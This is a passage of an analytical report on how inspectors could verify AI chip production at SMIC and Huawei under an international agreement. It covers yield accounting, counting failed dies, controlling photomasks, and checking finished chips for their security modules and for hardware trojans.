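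Inspectors would not need the approximation, since they could count the dies in a photograph. It is more useful for checking published claims. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and calculates that 50,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield would supply 400,000 Ascend 910Cs. The arithmetic is correct, because 50,000 wafers hold 4 million dies, of which 800,000 would function, and each chip takes two. However, the calculation leaves out packaging losses.

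SemiAnalysis's claim that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month" fails the same check. That many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, and at a 30 percent yield only 480,000 of them would work. The claim would make sense if "month" should read "year", because a year's production at that rate would include about 5.8 million working dies.

### Why a formula cannot supply the yield

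The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall on a wafer at random, like raindrops on a pavement. If there are D defects per square centimetre and any single defect ruins a die, the chance that a die of area A has none is:

Y = e^(−AD)

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives a yield of 26 percent for the 665-square-millimetre die and 45 percent for the 400-square-millimetre one. A wafer would hold about 21 working dies of the larger size or 64 of the smaller. Epoch AI thinks this difference in yield is the likely reason Huawei moved to smaller dies for the Ascend 950, which depends more heavily on SMIC's fabs than the 910C did.

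Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a burst of particles may put ten defects on one die and leave its neighbours clean, so fewer dies fail than the Poisson model predicts. Fabs therefore often use a negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

The extra number, α, describes how the defects cluster, and a lower value means tighter clusters. With the same 0.2 defects per square centimetre and an α of 2, the yields rise to 36 and 51 percent. Engineers also add terms for faults that recur in the same place on every wafer, and for spare circuits that keep a die usable despite a defect. They choose these terms to fit their own test results, so the model can't serve as an independent check on those results.

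Inspectors might try to get around this by comparing two products from the same line. In one example, Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 percent for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. The Poisson model then implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of 12 percent for an 800-square-millimetre die. The same defect density would give the 910C's die a yield of 18 percent. But if α is 2, the phone chip's 70 percent implies a yield of 26 percent for the 910C die. A fab could defend either figure with a respectable model. Inspectors could therefore use the comparison to detect a wild claim, such as a yield of 5 percent, but not a yield falsified by a few percentage points.

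### What a false yield could hide

Suppose that in the invented month the true die yield is 35 percent but the fab reports 30 percent. Five percent of the 1.6 million dies, or 80,000 working dies, then go unreported. With two dies per package and the same packaging losses, they would make 32,000 chips a month, or 384,000 a year, which is almost half of most estimates of Huawei's entire output in 2025. Counting wafers would not reveal this, because no wafer is missing and every carrier that passes the gate holds the number of wafers on its label.

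A five-point gap would not look suspicious either, because published yields for SMIC differ by more. The CSIS report puts SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at 20 percent for fully functional chips, while Mizuho's estimate for the 910C is 30 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that about four in five of Cambricon's dies miss their targets, a yield of about 20 percent. These figures may not measure the same thing. If Mizuho's 30 percent includes packaging losses of a fifth, the die yield alone would be 37.5 percent.

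Yields also change. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC will very likely beat its forecasts as the process matures. A host state could conceal chips by reporting each improvement a few months late.

Inspectors could catch a large lie about yield by retesting wafers themselves. If the yields of individual wafers scatter by ten percentage points around the average, a random sample of 100 wafers would fix that average to within about one point, which is enough to tell 30 percent from 35. Small lies would be much harder to catch. Hiding the dies for 10,000 chips would lower the reported yield by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because 19.2 million dies are tested in a year. Inspectors would have to retest some 840,000 dies to measure the yield that precisely.

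### Counting the failures

Inspectors can avoid most of this difficulty by accounting for every die, working or not. If 1.6 million dies enter the probe test and the fab declares 480,000 of them good, it must present the other 1,120,000 for crushing. A fab that reported a yield of 30 percent when the true yield was 35 percent would gain nothing, because it would have to crush 80,000 working dies to make the count match.

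The packaging process makes the dies easier to count. Before a saw cuts the wafer, workers mount it on sticky film in a frame. A machine then lifts off the dies that the wafer map lists as good, and the failed ones stay on the film in their original positions. A photograph of the frame then shows a gap for each die removed. Twenty thousand wafers a month is about 670 frames a day, which one automated camera could photograph. Inspectors would compare the number of gaps with the number of dies entering assembly, and then follow the frame to the crusher.

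Inspectors would have to keep the frame in sight throughout. Otherwise the host state could remove working dies that the map falsely lists as failures and replace them with real failures from undeclared wafers, and the count would still match. Inspectors could also retest some of the listed failures on the spot. In the example, five of every 70 dies on the failed list actually work, so 32 random retests would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If the host state understated the yield by only a tenth of a percentage point, inspectors would need about 1,600 retests, still far fewer than the 840,000 needed to measure the yield itself. The retests would be worthless if the host state's engineers could secretly program the tester to reject good dies, so inspectors would need a test program they had examined.

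Failed packages, of which there are 48,000 in the invented month, need the same treatment. If the fab understated the packaging yield by five percentage points, it would hide 12,000 finished chips, including their memory, which is usually scarcer than the logic dies. Engineers will also want to keep some failed dies and packages to find out what went wrong. The account can allow for that if inspectors log each one, seal it when nobody is working on it, and watch it being crushed afterwards.

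### Dies that partly work

Crushing the failed dies would matter even if the host state reported its yield honestly, because many of them can still be used. A die can fail because one of its processing cores is broken, or because it runs too slowly or at the wrong voltage. Tom's Hardware notes that some Cambricon dies that miss their targets could still go into lower-power or lesser products. Chipmakers routinely switch off the faulty part of a chip and sell the chip as a lower grade. Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second across its variants, according to Epoch AI. Grading could produce this range, although Epoch AI does not give the reason for it.

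A state equipping a secret data centre could accept dies that were too slow or used too much power to sell. Suppose that, besides the 30 percent of dies that pass, another 15 percent would run with a quarter of their cores switched off. That would be 240,000 dies in the hypothetical month, three times as many as the false yield hid, and the fab's test logs would correctly list every one of them as a failure.

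The safest rule would be to count every die that is not crushed as an AI die, whatever its grade. The host state would probably resist this. When only a fifth or a third of dies meet the full specification, the lower grades are worth a lot of money, and the fab may want to store them until it has a suitable product for them. An agreement could let the fab sell lower-grade dies, provided it packages them at a declared plant and each finished chip has the required governance features and its own register entry. Inspectors could seal stored dies and set a date by which the fab must either package or crush them.

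If the agreement limits total computing power instead of the number of chips, a fab could give good dies a low grade, switch off some of their cores during inspection and switch them on again later. To prevent this, the fab would have to disable the cores permanently, for instance by blowing fuses on the die, and inspectors would have to check samples.

### What outsiders can work out about Huawei

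No foreign inspector has access to SMIC's lot logs or wafer maps, so outsiders have to estimate almost every entry in the balance. Their figures for Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 812,000 AI chips.

The lowest figure comes from the US Commerce Department. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, and SemiAnalysis considers it significantly inaccurate. SemiAnalysis's own September 2025 forecast of 805,000 chips included those with dies from TSMC, so the two figures may count different sets of chips.

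Several other estimates are close to SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI estimated about 800,000, and Mizuho and the research firm Bernstein estimated about 700,000. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports an estimate of about 812,000 from the market researcher IDC. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI says it gave SemiAnalysis's number for the 910C more weight than the others.

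Similar chip totals can also correspond to quite different amounts of silicon, because each 910C combines two 910B dies. SemiAnalysis's total consists of 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, which need 1.46 million working dies. Bernstein's consists of 350,000 of each, which need 1.05 million. SemiAnalysis's total is 15 percent higher in chips and 39 percent higher in dies.

Confusion between dies and chips could distort the figures for 2026 as well. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites people familiar with a plan for as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, which would need 3 million dies. Gulf News' sources also said the projections included dies already in stock and Huawei's internal yield estimates, so even Huawei's plan was not a simple count of new production.

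SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many more than Huawei would assemble, so dies would accumulate. In the same article, it estimates that Huawei could produce 1.175 million chips that year if memory were no constraint. It does not explain the difference between the two totals, but packaging losses of about a fifth would account for it.

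Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ even more. SemiAnalysis expected its advanced lines to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a February report by the newspaper Nikkei that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. Part of the gap may exist because SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, while Nikkei reported actual output. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more for 2026, but that includes older 22-nanometre processes. Hua Hong's new 7-nanometre line adds little so far. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

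SMIC's financial results are not enough to work out how many AI chips it makes. Eastland (2026) reports in *是时候重估中芯国际了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes chips on older processes, and SMIC does not disclose its AI revenue separately.

TSMC publishes its wafer revenue for each process, so Epoch AI could estimate the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. Its estimates for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 were still 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Estimates of finished chips also differed, with Epoch AI's model of NVIDIA's sales coming out about 15 percent below the company's own figure for its Blackwell chips. TSMC and NVIDIA disclose much more than SMIC does, and neither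 was trying to hide anything.

The most important unknown for an inspection regime is how much of SMIC's advanced capacity the declared AI chips use. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. With a die yield of 45 percent and a packaging yield of 80 percent, making them would take about 2,400 wafers a month, or 4 percent of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for that year. If the die yield were 20 percent instead, it would take about 5,500 wafers a month, more than a quarter of the output that Nikkei reported.

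In the first case SMIC would have plenty of room for undeclared AI wafers, and in the second much less. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design, which points towards the second case. But SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC would stop holding back Ascend production by the end of 2025. Inspectors with one camera at the first machine and another at the probe tester could find out within a few months which case is closer to the truth.

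## Could inspectors control production at the photomasks?

Cameras at the first machine and the probe tester could count SMIC's wafers, but they would not show whether the dies on those wafers follow the approved design. Inspectors could check the design at the photomasks and use the masks to count the wafers a second time. Published proposals for AI agreements contain little about masks, and the closest is Baker's suggestion to put instruments on chip-making machines. An inspection procedure therefore has to start from how mask shops and fabs already work.

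### From layout to mask

A mask is a quartz plate six inches square and about a quarter of an inch thick (Intel, 2026). A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through the mask and prints its pattern on the wafer at a quarter of the size. It prints one rectangle, moves the wafer along and prints the next. Each rectangle has room for only one die as large as those in Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the scanner repeats the pattern about 80 times to cover a wafer.

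SMIC needs many masks because it has no extreme ultraviolet machines. Older scanners can print 7-nanometre structures only by exposing the wafer several times, according to heise online. Engineers split lines that are too close together across two, three or four masks. Kasprowicz's *EUV Mask Technology and Economics*, a presentation by the mask maker Photronics, gave an early projection of more than 80 masks for a typical 7-nanometre design made this way, compared with 66 at 14 nanometres. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* reports that mask makers averaged 76 masks per set for chips of roughly this class in 2016 and 2017. NVIDIA's H100, made on a finer process, needs 89, according to Electronic Design. Eighty masks per set is a reasonable working figure for SMIC.

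The pattern on a mask differs from the layout the designer drew. The shapes are narrower than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so the printed image blurs, with rounded corners and shortened lines. Engineers compensate by distorting the pattern on the mask, a technique called optical proximity correction.

*A methodology of integrated post tape-out flow for fast design to mask* (Hung, 2005) explains how SMIC turned a layout file into mask data. The fab checked the layout against its design rules, shrank or combined shapes where its process required it, applied the correction, checked the result, and split it into simple shapes that a mask-writing machine could draw. SMIC also altered some customers' layouts before its own correction, removing small notches and built-in corrections.

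Modern masks differ from the layout even more. Many carry assist features, thin lines that sharpen neighbouring shapes but are too small to print themselves. A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* recalls that assist features became an industry standard within a few years. Making the mask also distorts the pattern. An editorial by D. N. Dunn of IBM Research, printed with Lercel and Kasprowicz's *Analyzing EUV Mask Costs* (2017), shows four versions of one simple pattern: the bars as drawn, the shape the light should print, the corrected shape, and the slightly different shape that ends up on the mask.

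A hash of the mask data would not match a hash of the layout file, even at an honest fab. Inspectors would need another way to show that both describe the same chip.

### What a set costs and how long it takes

Baas's *Photomasks*, a set of university lecture slides, cites a 2016 estimate by AMD's chief technology officer of $8 million to $10 million for a 7-nanometre mask set. Kasprowicz gives prices of $165,000 for each mask used in immersion scanners, which print the finest layers through a film of water, and $65,000 for each simpler mask. At those prices, a set of 80 masks split equally between the two types would cost $9.2 million, which is within the AMD estimate. The cost may be higher today, since SemiAnalysis describes mask sets as rising in cost much faster than wafers.

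The correction takes a lot of computing. NVIDIA, which sells software for this job, says a typical mask set takes 30 million processor hours or more, or about a month on 40,000 processors. It also says its AI chips can do overnight what used to take two weeks.

In surveys by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, the average mask took nearly 8.3 hours to write on a conventional machine (eBeam Initiative, 2018) and 12.14 hours on the newer multi-beam machines (TMCnet, 2020). Semiconductor Engineering gives an average turnaround of 11 days for a mask of the 7-nanometre class, including data preparation, inspection and any repairs. Shops work on many masks in parallel, but writing a full set of 80 would occupy one conventional machine for about four weeks.

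### Why masks make a good checkpoint

A fab can't mass-produce a chip without a complete set of masks, and a single set can print many thousands of wafers. In the earlier hypothetical month, inspectors would have 20,000 wafers to track if they followed wafers, but only about 80 masks, plus spares, if they followed masks. Fabs already keep close track of their masks. TSMC's *Mask Services* describes regular checks for scratches, particles and ageing, and a computer system that links its mask operations with its fabs.

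Masks are also easier to examine than chips. The pattern on a mask is four times larger than on the wafer, and each mask holds a single layer on an open surface, while a finished die has dozens of stacked layers. Inspectors can examine a mask without destroying it. Approving a mask approves that layer of every die the fab prints from it, so inspectors don't have to rely on a sample of chips.

Masks could be better evidence of some kinds of tampering than the finished silicon. Designers assemble a chip from small ready-made circuits called standard cells. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports pairs of these cells that perform opposite functions but look the same in electron-microscope images taken from the back of finished chips. If the same process made both cells in a pair, they should still differ on at least one mask, so a comparison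 that covered every mask should reveal a swap.

A perfect match between the masks and the approved layout would prove only that the fab is printing that layout. If the designer had hidden a flaw in it, the masks would reproduce the flaw. Experts would first have to check the layout against the circuit description, and Baker and colleagues list this check as an open research problem.

### A possible inspection procedure

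No treaty has used masks this way, but inspectors could combine ordinary factory checks with standard cryptography:

1. Before anyone makes a mask, the designer divides each layer of the approved layout into small tiles and computes a hash of each tile together with a secret random number. The designer then gives inspectors one hash computed from all the others. Later, the designer can show inspectors any tile and prove that it belongs to the approved layout, without revealing the rest.
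2. The fab makes the same kind of commitment to the corrected data for each mask. Inspectors choose tiles and simulate what the corrected shapes would print, then compare the result with the approved layout. The eBeam Initiative's survey found up to 3.2 terabytes of data for a single layer, which a computer reading one gigabyte a second could hash in under an hour.
3. When a plate is finished, inspectors compare it with the corrected data. They also photograph tiny flaws near its edge, so that they can recognise the same plate later.
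4. Inspectors put the plate in a carrier with their own tag and seal, and the fab keeps it in a store that their cameras watch.
5. At the scanner, a camera records which plate goes in, when it comes out, and which wafers pass through in between.
6. Once a mask wears out or the fab replaces it, inspectors watch someone break it.

The comparison in step 3 can only catch changes in the areas inspectors check. A die of 665 square millimetres divides into 66,500 tiles a tenth of a millimetre wide. If the fab had altered one tile on a mask, inspectors who checked 1,000 tiles at random would have a 1.5 percent chance of finding it. Random checks would quickly expose an entirely different chip but would probably miss one sabotaged circuit. Inspectors could examine every tile around the circuits that store keys and check signatures, but a single wire elsewhere might bypass those circuits.

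Scanning the whole mask would be safer. Mask shops already inspect finished masks for defects, so inspectors could use the same machines with the committed data as the reference. They would also need to test the machines, perhaps with a mask containing a few alterations that only they knew about.

### Counting wafers by their exposures

A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month with 80 masks would make 1.6 million scanner passes a month. Each mask should be used for the same number of passes, after inspectors allow for unfinished and scrapped wafers. To hide a wafer from this count, the fab would have to falsify about 80 entries across several machines.

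Repeat exposures complicate the count. When a layer prints badly, workers strip off the light-sensitive coating and print the layer again. If this happened to 2 percent of wafers at each layer, every mask would have about 400 extra exposures a month, and a fab could try to pass off 400 undeclared wafers as repeats. Cameras that read wafer serial numbers at the scanner would make this difficult, because a genuine repeat has a number that the camera has already recorded for that mask. If the fab copied an existing number onto an undeclared wafer, the records would show one wafer needing a second exposure at all 80 layers, which is implausible when only 2 percent of wafers need one at any given layer.

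Even without access to the scanner, inspectors could roughly estimate the maximum production from the time each mask spends outside its store. Kasprowicz assumes that an immersion scanner can make 250 passes an hour and a simpler machine 200. Printing one layer on 20,000 wafers a month would then take 80 to 100 hours. If a mask were out for 300 hours in a month, inspectors would want to know why. They would have to add up the hours for every copy of the same mask, because fabs keep spares.

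An agreement could go further and put the masks in a store that opens only with keys from both sides. Inspectors could then stop production by withholding a single mask, or enforce a cap on output by limiting the hours it was available. A host state might well refuse to give foreign inspectors this power. It could also make a replacement mask in about 11 days, so the store would delay a determined state only briefly unless inspectors also watched the scanners.

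### SMIC's own mask shop

SMIC makes masks itself. Its *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) lists photomask manufacturing among the services that support its main business. SMIC (2019) reported that it had developed China's first 14-nanometre masks and had the country's most advanced mask production capacity.

Those earlier results don't mention 7-nanometre masks, but SMIC's own mask shop is the most likely source of them. According to a review of company reports reposted in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, one leading independent Chinese mask maker supplies chip masks for processes of 90 nanometres and above, and has only got as far as validating its 40- and 28-nanometre masks. A forum post is weak evidence, though the gap between 28 and 7 nanometres is large.

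UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, buys masks from other companies, so inspectors there could compare its stock with its suppliers' invoices. SMIC has an in-house mask shop, so inspectors would have no outside seller's records to check and would need to watch the shop itself. They could count the blank plates that arrive and make sure that each one becomes a registered mask or a reject. They should also watch the rejects being broken, because a plate that fails commercial inspection might still print enough working dies for a secret data centre.

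Inspectors would also have to cover the masks at Hua Hong's 7-nanometre plant. If Huawei moved a design there, the plant would probably need a new set of masks, because the optical correction in the masks depends on each fab's machines and materials. Inspectors would have to approve the new set even if the layout had not changed.

### Duplicate sets and single swapped masks

The price of a second mask set would not deter a state. A $10 million set adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000. A speaker in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* notes that even commercial customers can accept high mask prices for advanced computing chips.

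Making the duplicate mask set would use 80 blank plates and about four weeks of a conventional mask writer's time, because such a machine can write only about 1,000 masks a year. Inspectors at the mask shop who counted the blanks and had their own cameras on the writers should notice both.

But a state might need to replace only one mask to remove a governance feature. The new mask would cost $65,000 to $165,000 at Kasprowicz's prices and take less than a day to write. The fab could print almost every layer from the approved masks and use the altered one for a few hundred wafers. The altered mask would fit in a briefcase and could come from a shop the inspectors had never visited.

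Inspectors therefore have their best chance of catching a false mask at the scanner, where the fab has to load it wherever it was made. A camera there would show whether a plate lacked the right tag and flaws. The check works only on scanners that inspectors know about, so a state could still use a duplicate mask set at an undeclared fab.

A new mask shop would be a large project. Longtu, a Chinese mask maker, plans to spend 1.95 billion yuan and three years on a line for 40- to 28-nanometre masks, according to another post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Pan Jian's *光掩模* (2025), a Chinese brokerage report on photomasks, says the country's mask makers depend mainly on imported equipment and materials. Foreign suppliers' sales records could therefore help inspectors find mask-writing machines.

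### Revisions, repairs and shared masks

Honest fabs also change their masks. SMIC's annual report describes a trial batch, then a "risk production" stage in which engineers improve the yield and the process, and finally mass production. The fab may adjust the optical correction during risk production, which would change the mask data and its hash even if the layout stayed the same. Masks are also returned because of mistakes. In a 2017 eBeam Initiative survey reported by Semiconductor Engineering, mask makers named data preparation errors as the leading cause of returns, at 28 percent.

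When a photomask's design data changes, inspectors could compare the old and new versions using XOR, an operation SMIC's engineers already use that leaves only the areas where two patterns differ. Inspectors would then need to check only those differences and scan the new photomask. They would also have to rescan photomasks after repairs, because a repair tool adds or removes material and so could alter the circuit.

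The checks would need to be fast. A mask specialist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* says many customers now worry more about delivery time than about cost. If inspection added a week to an 11-day turnaround, the fab could reasonably complain and would have a good excuse to ask for exemptions.

Some masks carry several designs. TSMC offers shared mask sets that let customers split the cost of prototypes, and one mask could hold an AI die beside unrelated chips. A mask for a single product can also hold more than one copy of the die. Two of the 400-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 could fit on one mask if their shape allows, and the fab might leave a governance feature out of only one of them. Inspectors should therefore approve the whole mask. They would also need at least a brief look at the masks for phone chips and other products, in case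 a set labelled for one of those products prints AI dies.

### Changes that never appear on a mask

Some machines draw circuits on a wafer with a beam of electrons and need no mask. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes one such Chinese machine, Xizhi, which can switch to a new layout quickly because it doesn't need new masks. The paper also stresses that advanced chipmaking needs high throughput. If drawing one large die took as long as writing one mask, a layer with 80 dies would take about four weeks per wafer. A machine built for wafers may be faster, but a scanner can expose hundreds of wafers an hour.

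A state could instead print the wafers from approved masks and then use an electron beam only to redraw a few connections in each die. This might be practical for the 500 or so wafers that could supply 10,000 chips. An electron-beam machine would not stand out, because fabs use similar equipment to inspect wafers. Inspectors would need to list all electron-beam machines, find out which ones can write patterns, and record the wafers that enter them.

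Fabs also control how transistors behave by implanting small amounts of other elements, known as dopants. Dorschel and colleagues note that changes in doping can alter a circuit without being obvious in images of the chip. To change only selected transistors, a fab would normally need a different mask for the implant, and inspectors could catch that mask. A change in the dose needs no new mask, but it affects every transistor exposed in that step.

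A designer working with the fab could prepare for this by including in the approved layout a random-number circuit whose output is random at the declared dose but predictable at a slightly different one, while the rest of the chip still runs. Every mask would match and every exposure count would add up, so inspectors would have to look for the fault in the finished chips.

Dorschel and colleagues think no practical defence is possible against a fab with unlimited freedom to cheat, so they study only swapped cells. They assume a customer who sends a design to the fab and examines what comes back. Inspectors who controlled the masks and watched the scanners would leave the fab fewer ways to cheat, but they would also need records of the implant doses from instruments that the host state could not adjust.

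## Can a finished chip be shown to contain the agreed feature?

Even if inspectors checked every mask and recorded every implant dose, they would still need to examine finished chips, at least to find what those checks had missed. Scher and Thiergart note that methods which rely on AI chips to report their own location require the manufactured chips to have the correct mechanisms. To confirm that they do, inspectors would have to determine whether the declared design is sound, whether the silicon matches it, and whether the chips nobody has examined match the ones inspectors took apart.

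### What a demonstration can show

A host state would probably offer a demonstration in which an inspector picks a chip, checks its attestation, and tries to load firmware with a false signature, which the chip rejects. The test takes minutes and does no damage, so inspectors could run it on every chip. Any chip that failed would lack a working feature.

Passing a test shows only how the chip behaved during that test. The design might include another way to start the processor that the inspector did not try, and no inspector can try every possibility. If a hidden mode opened only to a secret 128-bit number, a tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 10²² years to try every number.

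A correct answer to a self-test also doesn't show which circuits produced it. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, warns that a tampered chip could include extra circuitry that fakes the right answers. Even if one chip is untampered, the next one on the tray may be tampered with and still pass.

### Reviewing the design

Design software turns the chip's source code into a netlist, a list of all the logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then places the gates on the die and routes the wires to produce the layout. Reviewers would read the source code, but the fab prints the layout, so reviewers would also have to show that the source code, netlist and layout all describe the same circuit.

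Chip companies have tools for checking that a layout matches its source code. In equivalence checking, a program tries to prove that the source code and the netlist would give the same outputs for every possible input. Another program works backwards from the shapes in the layout to the gates and wires they form, and compares the result with the netlist. Baker and colleagues mention a different approach, in which inspectors rerun the design software and see whether they get the same layout. But the software may give a different result each time, and running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

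All these checks depend on the fab's cell library, which records what each standard cell does. If SMIC's library misdescribed a cell, a false design could pass. Inspectors should therefore work out each cell's function from its transistors. They would have to do this only once for each library, even if a design uses the same cell millions of times.

A layout that matches the source code can still contain a flaw from the source code. Reviewers can look for such flaws with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a circuit always has a stated property. For example, they could try to prove that no sequence of inputs can start the processor before the signature check has succeeded. Such a proof would cover every possible sequence, including the ones that ordinary testing doesn't try.

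However, a proof covers only the properties that someone specified. The proof about the signature check would not show whether the device key could leak through a test port. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described formal verification as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they thought AI could reduce the cost. They recommended it for designs with a narrow function.

Reviewers would also have to look for accidental flaws, because a host state could exploit them as easily as deliberate ones. The record of commercial security hardware is not reassuring. Baker and colleagues cite the case of a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification.

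The first firmware a chip runs needs the same review. Manufacturers often write it permanently into the silicon, and it starts the chain of measurements that attestation depends on. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware could hide its presence from those measurements. They suggest that inspectors physically scan the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the small part that runs first.

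### Does the security module control the rest of the chip?

Several projects publish designs for a root of trust, a small security module that holds the device key and checks the firmware. A host state could copy one of these designs exactly, and reviewers might find nothing wrong with it, but Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would still have to confirm that the module is a working part of the chip and not a decoy. A decoy could sign every message correctly while another circuit started the processor with any firmware the owner chose.

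To rule this out, inspectors would have to trace the module's connections and establish at least that:

- the processor cores cannot start until the module releases them;
- firmware can reach the cores only after the module has checked it;
- no test port or second controller can bypass the module;
- nobody can switch the module off after the inspection.

The last point matters because, according to Baker and colleagues, hardware often includes an option to disable secure boot.

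Software can do much of the tracing by starting at the signal that releases the cores and working backwards through every gate that affects it. If any route avoids the security module, the designer has to explain why. This search needs the netlist of the whole die, so the host state could not satisfy inspectors by disclosing only the module.

Chips with two logic dies, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, need an additional check. Either each die must have its own module, or the module on one die must control both. In the second case, inspectors would have to confirm that the die without a module can't run on its own, because otherwise the state could package it separately as an ungoverned chip.

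A small, single-purpose module would be the easiest to review. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended such modules, but leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's instead used a processor with broader functions.

### Comparing the silicon with the layout

An electron microscope can resolve the smallest transistors, but it can image only the surface. Mirko Holler, a physicist quoted in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, says the electrons do not travel far enough into the material. A laboratory therefore has to remove the layers one by one, which destroys the chip.

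Technicians take off the package, expose a layer by etching or polishing, and photograph it in thousands of overlapping tiles. They then remove that layer and photograph the next. Software joins the tiles, traces the wires and contacts, and compares the shapes with the layout. It can also rebuild the netlist from the traced layers.

Later research on this method has built on the experiment that Puschner, Moos and colleagues reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctoral research, made on processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. They could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

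The red team made ten changes to the file for each chip. In four places, the altered file showed a filler cell, which only fills a gap, where the chip had a logic cell. In the other six, it showed a different logic cell from the one in the chip. The blue team, which did not know where the changes were, milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer, and used software to compare every cell with the file.

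| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from dust or debris, and a single hair could hide a whole row of cells on that chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers thought a clean room, a microscope designed for imaging chips and better software would improve the results.

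Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 and found all of the changes. They point out that designers can avoid the look-alike cells the team identified.

The experiment tested only whether the silicon matched the file. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, but inspectors would first have to confirm this through the design review. The blue team also photographed only the layer that contains the cells, so it would probably have missed a change to the wiring above them.

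The blue team found every added cell, even on the 28-nanometre chip. Inspectors could take advantage of this by requiring a layout with little spare room around the security module, so that a fab would have to replace or move something to fit in a new circuit. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, practised this kind of defence by fixing weaknesses in layouts before manufacture, while three experts acted as attackers.

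### From 28 nanometres to SMIC's process

SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process is several generations ahead of the one used for the chip with the smallest features in the experiment. Process names no longer match any single dimension on the chip, but SMIC's cells are certainly much smaller. Research on complete reverse engineering has also concentrated on older chips. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* reports interim work on a full procedure for chips at 40 nanometres and below.

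Electron microscopes can image even the latest transistors, as Huang notes, so resolution is not the main obstacle. Baker and colleagues add that companies already take chips apart layer by layer to investigate failures and patent disputes. Those investigations can focus on one suspicious spot, but inspectors looking for a hidden change would not know where it was.

The amount of silicon is a much bigger problem. A logic die in the Ascend 910C has almost 700 times the area that Puschner and colleagues examined on their 28-nanometre chip. At their speed, one microscope would need nearly three years to photograph a single layer of one die. If false alarms occurred at the same rate per square millimetre, experts would have to resolve about 250,000 of them. Smaller features would raise both figures, since covering the same area with pixels a third as wide takes nine times as many.

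Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on the security module and its connections. If the module covers one square millimetre and needs nine times as many pixels as the same area of the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope could photograph one of its layers in about two weeks. Levi and Aeppli write in *The Naked Chip* (2022) that a modern processor has more than 15 layers of wiring, so photographing all the layers of the module might take seven months. The upper layers would go faster because their features are larger. But inspectors would also have to follow the wires that run across the die between the module and the processor cores.

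Baker and colleagues suggest spreading the work over many microscopes and many copies of the chip, with each copy taken down to a different layer. They also suggest using microscopes with several electron beams, and point out that some mask-writing machines have 260,000 beams. Both approaches would cost more, and using more copies would destroy more chips.

Dividing the layers between copies also works well only for a flaw present in every chip. If one chip in a hundred had a change in its fourth layer of wiring, the one copy that inspectors took down to that layer would almost certainly lack the change.

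### Looking inside without destroying the chip

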